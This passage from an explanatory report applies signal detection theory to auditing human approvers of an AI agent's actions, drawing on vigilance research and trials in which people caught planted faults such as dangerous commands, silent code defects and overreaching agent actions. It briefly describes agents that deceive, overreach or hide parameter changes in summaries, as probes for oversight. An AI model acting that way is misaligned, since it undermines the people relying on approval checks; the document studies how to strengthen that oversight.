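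A standard for unaided review can use the same units. Catching 90% of errors with an F of 5% requires a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93, or a d′² of about 8.6. The simulated reviewers have a d′² of about 2.7 without the checker. A test with 100 cases of each kind estimates d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, which is easily precise enough to show that they fall short, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 that the simulation assigns to one period without practice. To measure such a gradual loss, Gan and Gan suggest longer intervals between tests, more cases or pooling results across people.

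### When faults vary more than sound proposals

These calculations all assume that the two curves are equally wide. A single pair of rates can't test this, because an equal-variance model can fit any H and F exactly. There is reason to doubt it, because some faults are glaring and others are nearly invisible, which would make the curve for faulty items wider than the curve for sound ones.

The ratio s is the standard deviation of the sound curve divided by that of the faulty curve. Moving the threshold traces a straight line with slope s on a graph of z(H) against z(F). The slope is 1 if the curves are equally wide and below 1 if the faulty curve is wider. When the slope is below 1, d′ changes as the threshold moves, even if the curves stay where they are. More probes would only make the misleading estimate of d′ more precise.

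The measure d_a allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The measure d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When the slope s is 1, d_a equals d′. For the invented engineer, a slope of 0.5 gives a d_a of 2.10, compared with a d′ of 2.49.

Airport X-ray screening provides a direct test. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 professional screeners judge 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. Half the prohibited items were familiar from the screeners' training and half were new. In two blocks the screeners decided as they would at work. In the other two they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. This instruction should lower their threshold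 for rejecting a bag without making them better at finding prohibited items.

Sterchi and colleagues excluded ten screeners because they barely changed how often they rejected bags. The table shows the averages for the other 21. The researchers calculated d_a with a slope of 0.6, based on earlier baggage studies.

| Items and instruction | H | F | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, normal | 79% | 9% | 2.25 | 2.03 |
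| Familiar, stricter search | 90% | 25% | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New, normal | 58% | 9% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New, stricter search | 71% | 25% | 1.27 | 1.19 |

The instruction significantly lowered d′ for both kinds of item but did not significantly change d_a. An auditor relying on d′ would have concluded that the screeners had become worse at their job, when they had mostly become more willing to reject items.

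The instruction could also have changed how well the screeners searched, in which case d′ should have changed. Eye tracking makes this less likely, because the share of prohibited items that the screeners looked at did not change detectably. They also spent longer on each image, which should have improved their sensitivity if it had any effect. Still, the sample was small, and excluding a third of it may have made it unrepresentative. The slope estimates from this experiment were also imprecise. For familiar items, the median was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.75.

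A second experiment measured the slope more precisely without asking screeners to change their threshold. Instead, 124 screeners judged 128 images and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Data from 122 of them gave an average slope of 0.54 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.60) and a median of 0.50. If the normal model is right, a slope of 0.5 means that the evidence from bags with prohibited items has twice the standard deviation of the evidence from harmless bags.

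Sterchi and colleagues recommend looking at H and F before calculating sensitivity. If one rate rises while the other falls, the direction of the change in sensitivity is clear without assuming a slope. If both move in the same direction, they recommend calculating both d′, which assumes a slope of 1, and d_a with a slope of 0.5, as the two ends of a plausible range. They don't claim that the slope is always between 0.5 and 1. In one earlier baggage study it appeared to be above 1, and it may move closer to 1 when people find the targets very hard to detect.

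This advice suits an audit of approvers, although their slope could differ from baggage screeners'. Software faults probably vary in visibility at least as much as weapons in bags, which would lower the slope below 1. But sound proposals also vary, from one-line changes to long repairs, which would raise it again.

The assumed slope can reverse a conclusion about sensitivity. Suppose an engineer's H falls from 80% to 60% while F falls from 5% to 1%. With equal variance (a slope of 1), d′ rises from 2.49 to 2.58, so the engineer seems to have become slightly more sensitive and much less willing to reject. With a slope of 0.5, d_a falls from 2.10 to 1.79, so the engineer seems to have lost some sensitivity as well. The auditor should report both figures rather than choose between the explanations based on an untested slope.

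### What areas and confidence ratings add

The area under the ROC curve also measures sensitivity. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty proposal would seem more suspicious to the approver than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell them apart and 1 for someone who always can. Under the normal model, the area is Φ(d_a / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The invented engineer's area is 0.96 if the variances are equal and 0.93 if the slope is 0.5. One pair of rates does not determine the area, because many curves pass through the single point it gives.

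A measure called A′ estimates the area from that single point. When H is at least as high as F, the formula is:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

If H is below F, A′ is 0.5 − (F − H)(1 + F − H) / [4F(1 − H)]. For the invented engineer, A′ is 0.93. The calculation doesn't use a normal curve, and the result remains finite after a perfect score. For example, an H of 100% and an F of 5% give 0.99. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* (Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel, 2013) describes A′ as a common measure in certification and competency tests for airport screeners.

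An audit gains little by replacing d′ with A′. Both measures assume a symmetrical ROC curve, so A′ has the same problem as d′ when faults vary more than sound proposals. In the first screening experiment, the stricter instruction lowered A′ from 0.916 to 0.899 for familiar items and from 0.851 to 0.817 for new ones, and both changes were significant.

Confidence ratings give the auditor more points on the curve. In the second screening experiment, each screener chose one of two answers and then one of five confidence levels, which makes ten categories from the most confident rejection to the most confident approval. The analyst first counts only the most confident rejections as rejections and calculates H and F. Counting the next category as rejections too gives another pair, as if the screener had used a slightly lower threshold, and ten categories yield nine pairs. The analyst then converts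 the pairs to z and estimates s as the slope of the line through them.

Even one extra level of confidence would help. Suppose the invented engineer marks each rejection as sure or unsure, and sure rejections make up 1% of decisions on clean controls. The engineer should then mark 56% of the probes as sure rejections if the variances are equal, or 69% if the slope is 0.5. With enough probes, the auditor could tell which prediction was closer.

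With ratings, an analyst can also estimate the area without assuming normal curves, by joining the observed points with straight lines. Sterchi and colleagues call this estimate A_g, and it did not change significantly when their screeners lowered their thresholds. It tends to be too low when there are few points, and it relies on confidence ratings predicting well what people would do with a different threshold. Hautus points out that ratings also reduce the need to correct extreme scores, because an analyst can merge neighbouring categories until no rate is 0% or 100%.

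The main obstacle is collecting enough probes. The screeners each saw 64 images with a prohibited item in about 20 minutes, but an engineer in the invented team would need 32 weeks to see 64 probes. Pooling the eight engineers' responses would reduce this to four weeks, but combining people with different thresholds or abilities can distort the curve. People also have to vary their ratings. One screener in the second experiment gave every image the highest confidence rating, so the researchers had to exclude that person.

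## Does a falling hit rate mean less skill, more reluctance to reject, or unread approvals?

Suppose an engineer on the invented team starts with an H of 80% and an F of 5%, and H later falls to 60%. The engineer may have become worse at seeing faults, may want stronger evidence before rejecting anything, or may have started approving some proposals without reading them. F differs among these three cases.

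If the evidence weakens, the curve for faulty proposals moves closer to the curve for sound ones and the threshold stays at 1.645. F remains at 5%, and d′ falls from 2.49 to 1.90.

If only the approver's threshold for rejecting proposals changes, d′ stays at 2.49. The hit rate falls to 60% when the threshold rises to 2.23, and the approver then rejects only 1.3% of sound proposals.

If the engineer approves a share u of all proposals unread, both rates shrink by that share:

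observed H = (1 − u) × H when reading

observed F = (1 − u) × F when reading

With u at 25%, H is 0.75 × 80% = 60% and F is 0.75 × 5% = 3.75%. The table shows d′ and c for each case, calculated with the usual formulas.

| Cause | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Weaker evidence | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 | 0.99 |
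| A quarter approved unread | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 | 0.76 |

The bias measure, c, rises in every case, even when the threshold has not moved, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint shifts when the faulty curve does. A higher c is therefore poor evidence that an approver has become reluctant to reject.

### Unread approvals are a mixture of two states

The engineer who approves a quarter of proposals unread still has a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40 on the proposals they read, so neither their skill nor their threshold has changed. The formulas give a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 0.76 because they are meant for decisions that all come from the same process, and a quarter of these decisions involve no evidence. An auditor who relied on the formulas' figures would wrongly conclude that the engineer had become less skilled and more reluctant to reject.

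Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a more general version of this mixture. In their model, a person is either attentive and responds to the evidence, or has lapsed and guesses:

rejection rate = (1 − lapse rate) × rate when attentive + lapse rate × guess rate

The guess rate is the chance of a rejection during a lapse, so unread approval is a lapse with a guess rate of zero. Gyles and colleagues point out that yes-or-no data give only two numbers, H and F, too few to determine sensitivity, threshold, lapse rate and guess rate. An H of 60% and an F of 3.75% are equally consistent with the engineer who skips a quarter of the queue and with someone who reads everything with a d′ of 2.03. More probes and clean controls of the same kind would measure the two rates more precisely but would not show which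 description is right.

The distinction matters because H cannot exceed 1 − u. If an approver approves a quarter of proposals without reading them, H can be at most 75%, however skilled or strict that person is with the rest.

### What vigilance experiments have found

Psychologists have studied falling hit rates since the 1940s, though over minutes or hours rather than weeks. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double steps. Detections fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and then more slowly. This decline during a task is called the vigilance decrement.

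Early vigilance researchers mostly counted missed signals and ignored false alarms, so they could not tell the possible causes apart. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe the disagreement that followed when signal detection theory reached the field in 1963. That year, one team attributed the falling hit rate to a stricter threshold and another to a loss of sensitivity. A third team suggested that people sometimes stop attending to the display, which would reduce hits and false alarms together. Klein and Feltmate note that these lapses are hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. The invented engineer's unread approvals show the same pattern in the table.

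The strongest evidence for a real loss of sensitivity is a meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995), which covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell over time in the large majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.73. The size of the loss depended on the task, and in some kinds of task it was near zero when items came slowly but large when they came quickly.

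Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses are artefacts of very low false-alarm rates. If a person rarely raises a false alarm, F has no room to fall when the threshold rises, so the whole change shows up in H and looks like lower sensitivity. The same could happen in an audit. Suppose an engineer rejects none of 40 clean controls in either of two periods, but catches 16 of 20 probes in the first and 12 of 20 in the second. After the log-linear correction, F is 1.2% in both periods and d′ drops from 3.04 to 2.49, even if only the threshold has changed.

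To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people online to respond to words for four-legged animals during a 12-minute task. For one group, all the other words named common objects. For the other, some named animals without four legs, and these lures produced more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when the analysis included every word. When the analysis compared only targets with lures, the threshold for responding still rose but sensitivity did not fall.

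In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) objected that lures add a third category to a model built for two, so an analysis that leaves out the ordinary words no longer matches the task people performed. They also doubted whether a short, unsupervised online task was a fair test. They accepted that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of sensitivity, but pointed out that they also distort measures of bias, so this problem cannot show that bias is the true cause.

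The same critics later ran the task in a laboratory with 130 participants. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2019) replicated the earlier results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. This weakens the objection to online testing but does not address the objection about lures.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tried to avoid the problem by varying signal strength. A psychometric curve plots the share of "yes" responses against signal strength. A change of threshold shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it flatter. Lapses lower its top, because a person who isn't attending misses even the strongest signals. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task for 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

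The evidence for a higher threshold and more lapses has held up better than that for lower sensitivity. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a threshold shift, but only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 participants, reports decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though the task's fast pace and noisy images were meant to produce one. It also attributes an earlier study's apparent loss to a misspecified model. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), found that threshold shifts and lapses accounted for most of the decrement.

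The psychometric-curve studies used tasks that depended on seeing small physical differences, whereas an approver has to understand text. Gyles and colleagues used a number task that is somewhat closer to an approver's work. For 12 minutes, participants saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and judged whether they indicated malicious network activity. Among the 180 people analysed, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7% between the first and last four minutes. The threshold did not change and sensitivity slightly improved, so the hit rate barely moved. But one in five items was a signal. Gyles and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier digit task in which 2% or fewer were signals and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from one six-minute block to the next.

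Klein and Feltmate seem justified in concluding that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts of rare false alarms or of lapses, but that real losses can't be ruled out in every setting. For approvers, unread approvals and a higher threshold for rejecting seem likelier causes of a falling hit rate than lost sensitivity, because sensitivity losses are usually largest at a much faster pace than 100 reviews a week. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments followed people through months of reviewing.

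### What it costs to tell the causes apart by F

Because the three causes predict different values of F, an auditor could measure F with clean controls. Suppose the earlier F is known to be 5%, and the auditor wants a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a fall and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that has happened. For a one-sided test, the approximate number of clean controls is:

n = [(1.645 × √(F₀(1 − F₀)) + 0.842 × √(F₁(1 − F₁))) / (F₀ − F₁)]²

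F₀ is the old false-alarm rate and F₁ the new one. Detecting a fall from 5% to 1.3%, which would suggest a higher threshold, takes about 150 clean controls. They would produce 7 or 8 false alarms at the old rate and about 2 at the new one. Detecting a fall from 5% to 3.75%, which would suggest unread approvals, takes about 1,700 controls. In the invented team, that many would fill one engineer's entire queue for 17 weeks, and someone else would have to verify that every item was sound. The auditor would need even more controls in practice, because the old rate is only an estimate.

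An auditor can look for a threshold shift more easily in the ordinary approval log. Most rejections there are false alarms, so the rejection rate moves with F. The invented engineer's rate, 5.75% earlier, would fall only to 5.55% if the evidence weakened, but to 4.3% if the engineer approved a quarter of proposals unread and to 1.9% if the threshold rose. By the same formula, about 160 ordinary proposals are enough to detect the fall to 1.9%, which is less than two weeks of one engineer's work. Fewer faults from the agent could not explain so large a fall, because the rate would still be 5% if the agent made none. A change that made sound proposals easier to approve could explain it, so the auditor should then confirm the result with clean controls.

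Detecting the fall to 4.3% takes about 1,500 ordinary proposals, which one engineer reviews in 15 weeks. All eight engineers together review that many in two weeks, but pooling their reviews works only if the whole team has changed in the same way.

### Probes of graded difficulty

Unread approvals are easier to detect with probes that almost any reader would reject. One such probe might be a fix that deletes the production database, if the approver has to open the proposal to see the deletion. The next table extends the invented example to subtle probes, which the engineer originally catches 50% of the time, and glaring ones, which the engineer originally catches 99% of the time. It assumes that weaker evidence lowers d′ by about 24% at every level of difficulty.

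| Item | Rejected before the decline | Weaker evidence | Higher threshold | A quarter unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 5% | 5% | 1.3% | 3.75% |
| Subtle probe | 50% | 35% | 28% | 38% |
| Ordinary probe | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Glaring probe | 99% | 92% | 96% | 74% |

Glaring probes clearly distinguish unread approvals from the other two causes. If the engineer leaves a quarter of proposals unread, there is a 78% chance of five or more misses in 24 glaring probes. If the evidence has weakened instead, the chance is about 4%, and it is even lower with a higher threshold. So 24 glaring probes are about as useful for this purpose as 1,700 clean controls. At two probes a week, one engineer would need 12 weeks to see them, and during that time the audit would provide no data on ordinary faults.

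Subtle probes are less useful here because telling 35% from 28% takes about 270 of them. Clean controls or the log are better for separating weaker evidence from a higher threshold. Most audits have too few probes to fit a whole psychometric curve. Gyles and colleagues compared two blocks of 160 decisions for each of 180 people, and their tests on simulated data still tended to underestimate changes in the lapse rate. An auditor with a few dozen probes would do better to use two well-separated levels of difficulty.

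The method works only if attentive reviewers catch nearly all the glaring probes. If they catch only 85%, an auditor who expects 99% will mistake ordinary misses for unread approvals. A trial with reviewers who are known to be reading would provide the baseline. Skimming is harder to identify, because a reviewer who skims may catch a glaring fault and miss an ordinary one. The results would then suggest that the reviewer had weaker evidence to judge from, which is a reasonable description of skimming. Unread approvals may also cluster at the end of a shift, so the auditor should spread probes across the working day.

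### Reading times

Reading times can reveal some unread approvals without any probes. If an engineer approves a 200-line fix two seconds after it appears, the engineer has not read it. Every decision has a reading time, so if those times identified unread proposals correctly, an auditor could use a week of 100 decisions to estimate a u of 25% to within about 9 percentage points. The auditor could also calculate H for only the probes that the engineer had time to read. If that figure is still near 80%, neither skill nor threshold has changed much.

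Average response times are less informative, because slower responses to some proposals could hide very quick approvals of others. In laboratory tasks, inattention usually slows responses, and Klein and Feltmate describe early experiments in which response times rose as detections fell. An approver who stops reading becomes faster. Gyles and colleagues found that lapses increased while the average response time did not change (819 milliseconds at the start and 816 at the end). But their participants pressed a key only to report a signal, so most misses left no time to measure. An approval system records times for approvals as well as rejections, and the share of implausibly short approval times is a better measure than the average.

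A long reading time proves little, because the engineer may have left the proposal open while doing something else. Glaring probes can catch this inattention. It seems sensible to look at reading times and the ordinary rejection rate first, since both take almost no effort to check, and to add glaring probes if the cause is still unclear.

### Which remedy fits which cause

If results on glaring probes or reading times suggest that an approver is approving proposals without reading them, the approver probably has too many proposals or too little reason to read them. Sending fewer low-risk fixes for approval, rotating reviewers and scheduling breaks all address this. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or eliminated the decline in detection. They also report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect,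 so reminding approvers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

If the threshold has risen, the organisation should give approvers feedback on missed faults and state clearly when to reject. Feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Gyles and colleagues suggest that their participants' threshold stayed stable partly because the instructions gave them a number, 500, that separated normal from malicious activity on average. A written rule, such as rejecting any fix that can't be undone, might keep an approver's threshold stable in the same way. The organisation should also check whether it discourages rejections, for example by holding engineers responsible for delayed repairs.

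Weaker evidence calls for better information or more skill. The agent could submit smaller fixes with test results attached, and the approver could train on the kinds of fault they miss. Before arranging training, the auditor should check that the newer probes are no harder than the old ones, because harder probes would lower H and leave F at 5% even if the approver had not changed.

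## How often have people caught planted faults in AI work?

An auditor planning a catch-trial audit needs realistic starting values for H and F, and some idea of how much they vary between faults. The invented team's 80% and 5% were chosen for convenience. Several research groups have recently planted faults in AI output and counted how many of them people caught. Average hit rates ranged from 14% to 76%.

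### One dangerous command per person

In the largest of these trials, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

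The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The Wilson interval is narrow, from 11.6% to 15.8%, but it covers only sampling error. Each tester saw one probe, so the result doesn't measure how testers differ. The average would be the same if every tester had a 13.6% chance of blocking the command, or if about 14% of testers read every prompt and the rest read none.

A clearly dangerous command is an easy probe to spot, so the result probably reflects unread approvals more than skill. If attentive testers would block 99% of such commands, an H of 13.6% implies that testers approved about 86% of them unread. But some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway because they had nothing at risk, whereas an engineer repairing a live server has more reason to object.

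The hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one probe, so these rates come from different people, and the drop may not reflect a loss of vigilance. Suppose that careful testers block 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty testers block 5%. If mostly hasty testers reach 50 prompts before their probe appears, the late rate will be close to 5% even if no one becomes less vigilant. Showing each tester both an early and a late probe would avoid this problem. Anthropic does not say how many testers the 5% describes. If it were 100, the confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%.

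Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for these testers. It reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests in ordinary use, but that figure can't simply be used as F, because it comes from other people working on their own projects and includes correct rejections of harmful commands. It also covers only the requests that users were shown. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The remaining requests may be less routine than the ones the testers saw.

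d′ depends heavily on the choice of F. With an H of 13.6%, d′ is 1.23 if F is 1%, 0.78 if F is 3% and 0.18 if F is 10%. The same F also wouldn't apply to every kind of request, since the same company's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the trial when it announced that an automatic check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands. The outside vendor and the large sample make the trial more credible. Still, 13.6% is best treated as a planning value for people clicking through routine prompts in a low-stakes setting, not as an estimate for engineers who know the system they are protecting.

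### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* faced faults much harder to see. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The programmers resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome.

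Resolving a defect is harder than rejecting the work that contains it. In 30 cases the programmers recognised the defect after a relevant check, but in four they failed to repair it. They resolved two more defects without such a check. If they had only needed to reject the work, as an approver does, their hit rate would have been 42% to 45%. The study reports no false-alarm rate.

The average hides large differences between tasks:

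| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge class times | Joins classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List attendance | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report equipment status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
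| Merge tags | Separates tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

With about 12 people per task, each rate is imprecise, but the intervals for the hardest and easiest tasks (1% to 35% and 47% to 91%) do not overlap. An auditor who planted faults like the billing error in one quarter and faults like the class-time error in the next would see H fall sharply even if the approvers had not changed. Mixing such faults within a period also increases the number of probes an audit needs.

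The programmers resolved 10 of 36 defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one said afterwards that a failed task had made them suspect a trap. The increase could therefore come from feedback, practice or suspicion. The first-round figure is probably the better guide for approvers who do not expect a test, although its confidence interval is 16% to 44%.

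The programmers rarely noticed their own misses, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of 43 unresolved defects (79%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of reading would have caught the other defects. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

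The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful for a short time. This is the most striking comparison but also the weakest, because the 11 cases come from only six people and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, and a test that allowed for repeated results from the same people gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

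One more success among the 11 would raise the p-value of an ordinary Fisher test from about 0.03 to 0.14. One case may be missing, because the paper elsewhere gives the share resolved after a visible failure as 40%, which is 14 of 35, while these two groups add up to 13. An auditor should not schedule probes based on this result.

### Trials that also measured false alarms

Four other trials give both H and F, so d′ and c can be calculated from them.

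Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 experts to check an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The experts first scored the videos themselves, then rated how far they agreed with the AI's scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores.

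These rates give a d′ of −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13 and a c of 0.72, which indicates a clear bias towards acceptance. Dong and colleagues also used the agreement ratings to estimate the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.77. The equal-variance model predicts 0.79 for a d′ of 1.13, so it fits these data reasonably well.

The pooled d′ hides differences between kinds of error. The experts caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of scores that were too harsh, which gives d′ values of 1.31 and 1.03 with the same F. The size of the error mattered more than its direction. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so d′ rises from 0.73 to 1.41.

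The experts formed their own opinion of each video before seeing the AI's, which made faults easier to detect. The false-alarm rate is less reliable than one from clean controls, because a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments decided which scores were correct. The experts also had no action to block, so their stated disagreement may overstate how often they would have rejected a proposal.

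In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report a trial with decisions closer to an approver's. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only someone who knows the user's instruction and where the file came from can see the fault.

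Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt that only briefly described the action, volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe actions and 8% of safe ones. Adding the exact details of the action raised the rejection rate for unsafe actions to 57%, and adding the user's instruction and a full log raised it to 68%. The rate was 76% with an interface that organised the same facts into a statement of the action's consequences, but its advantage over the log was uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better.

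F also rose, to 14% with the consequence statement. With that interface, d′ was 1.77, up from 1.26 with the conventional prompt, and c was 0.19, down from 0.75. If all decisions were independent, the fall in c would be about four standard errors and the rise in d′ less than two. So the fuller interface probably made people more willing to reject actions, but there is weaker evidence that it made them better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. The conventional prompt left out evidence the volunteers needed, so the low H with that prompt is not necessarily a failure of vigilance.

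Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people without a software background. One group of 34 approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions during a simulated day of emails and travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks. The group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so F was 5.9%. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

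The rates again varied widely by item. Participants blocked 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of attempts to call the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so it is doubtful that approving it was a mistake. The hit rate for the other six actions is 68%. An auditor who plants debatable faults will underestimate H in the same way.

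In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers directly whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and these assertions described what a function should return. The programmers took about two minutes per question, so they were probably paying attention, but they identified only 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

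Kaufman and colleagues used a correct and an incorrect assertion for each function. For a function that finds the elements two lists share, programmers accepted 92% of the correct assertions and 90% of the incorrect ones. For a function about matching parentheses, they rejected 82% of both. An auditor who measured only H would see a high hit rate on the second function, even though the programmers could not tell the two versions apart. These are extreme examples, with roughly 14 answers behind each percentage, but they are a good reason to match each probe with a similar clean control.

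The table puts the four trials side by side. The values of d′ and c come from the reported rates.

| Trial | Faulty share of items | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 28% | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 50% | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.81 | 0.66 |
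| Kaufman and colleagues | 50% | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

All five values of c are positive, so every group leaned towards acceptance. The d′ values are probably a little too low for a typical individual, because averaging people with different thresholds gives a point below their shared ROC curve.

### Trials without a usable hit rate

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, came closer to a covert audit. Without warning the 55 students, they had their code-completion tool occasionally suggest a deliberately wrong line, such as one that reduced a counter the student needed to increase. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single key press also failed more of these checks (rank correlation 0.73).

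Much of that correlation may be automatic. Students failed a check by accepting the suggestion, so anyone who accepted most suggestions, good or bad, would fail most checks. Passing is also ambiguous, because students could pass by ignoring the suggestion, and they ignored about 36 suggestions each on average. Hutchison and colleagues report correlations but no overall catch rate, so the trial is more useful as a model for placing probes in ordinary work than as a source of planning values.

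*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people on a related problem, deception by an agent that an attacker has compromised. It reports that susceptibility was widespread and identifies a narrow focus on the task as one of six reasons. Its results do not translate directly into H, because noticing deception is not the same as rejecting a faulty proposal.

Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes an open-source test system aimed at rubber-stamping. The system plants misbehaviour such as hidden changes to a command's parameters, missing side effects and misleading summaries. It compares ordinary confirmation prompts with prompts that require people to predict, in their own words, what the agent is about to do. It counts both catches and objections to clean requests, which would yield H and F. Sabri has also described a pilot in high-school computer science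 classes, but neither abstract gives results.

### Choosing planning values

No group in these trials matched the invented engineer's d′ of 2.49, and none had an average H of 80%. Engineers who know their own systems may do better than volunteers and paid testers. But faults made up 28% to 50% of the items in the four trials with false-alarm rates, compared with 3% in the invented queue, and frequent faults give people more reason to be suspicious. That effect is uncertain. In another of Yan's groups, a model automatically approved the safest-looking actions, so 7 of the 10 requests people saw were excessive. They blocked 54%, no more than the group that saw every action.

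An organisation should therefore measure its own starting values in a pilot. Until then, it could plan for an H of 50% as well as 80%, and an F of 5% to 15%. If most approvers click through prompts unread, H could be below 20%.

The size of the decline to look for has to depend on the starting H. A fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of a quarter of catches. The same proportional loss from 50% would leave an H of 37.5%, a drop of only 12.5 points, and an approver who catches 14% of faults cannot drop 20 points at all. These trials are little help in deciding how large a decline to expect, because most lasted no more than an hour or two and none followed the same approvers through weeks of ordinary work.

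## How many probes show that vigilance has declined?

An audit detects a decline by comparing an approver's score on probes with an earlier or expected score. The auditor needs enough probes to tell a real fall in H from chance variation. The number depends on the error rate the auditor will accept and the smallest fall that matters.

### Error rates and the smallest decline of interest

The significance level is the chance that a test shows a decline when H has not changed, and power is the chance that it detects a real decline of a stated size. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 5% or 1% as the conventional significance levels and 80% or 90% as the conventional powers, but notes that some studies call for other values.

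The calculations below use a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. They are one-sided because the auditor is looking only for a fall in H. At 80% power, one real decline in five goes undetected, which may be too many if a missed decline does much more harm than an unnecessary training course.

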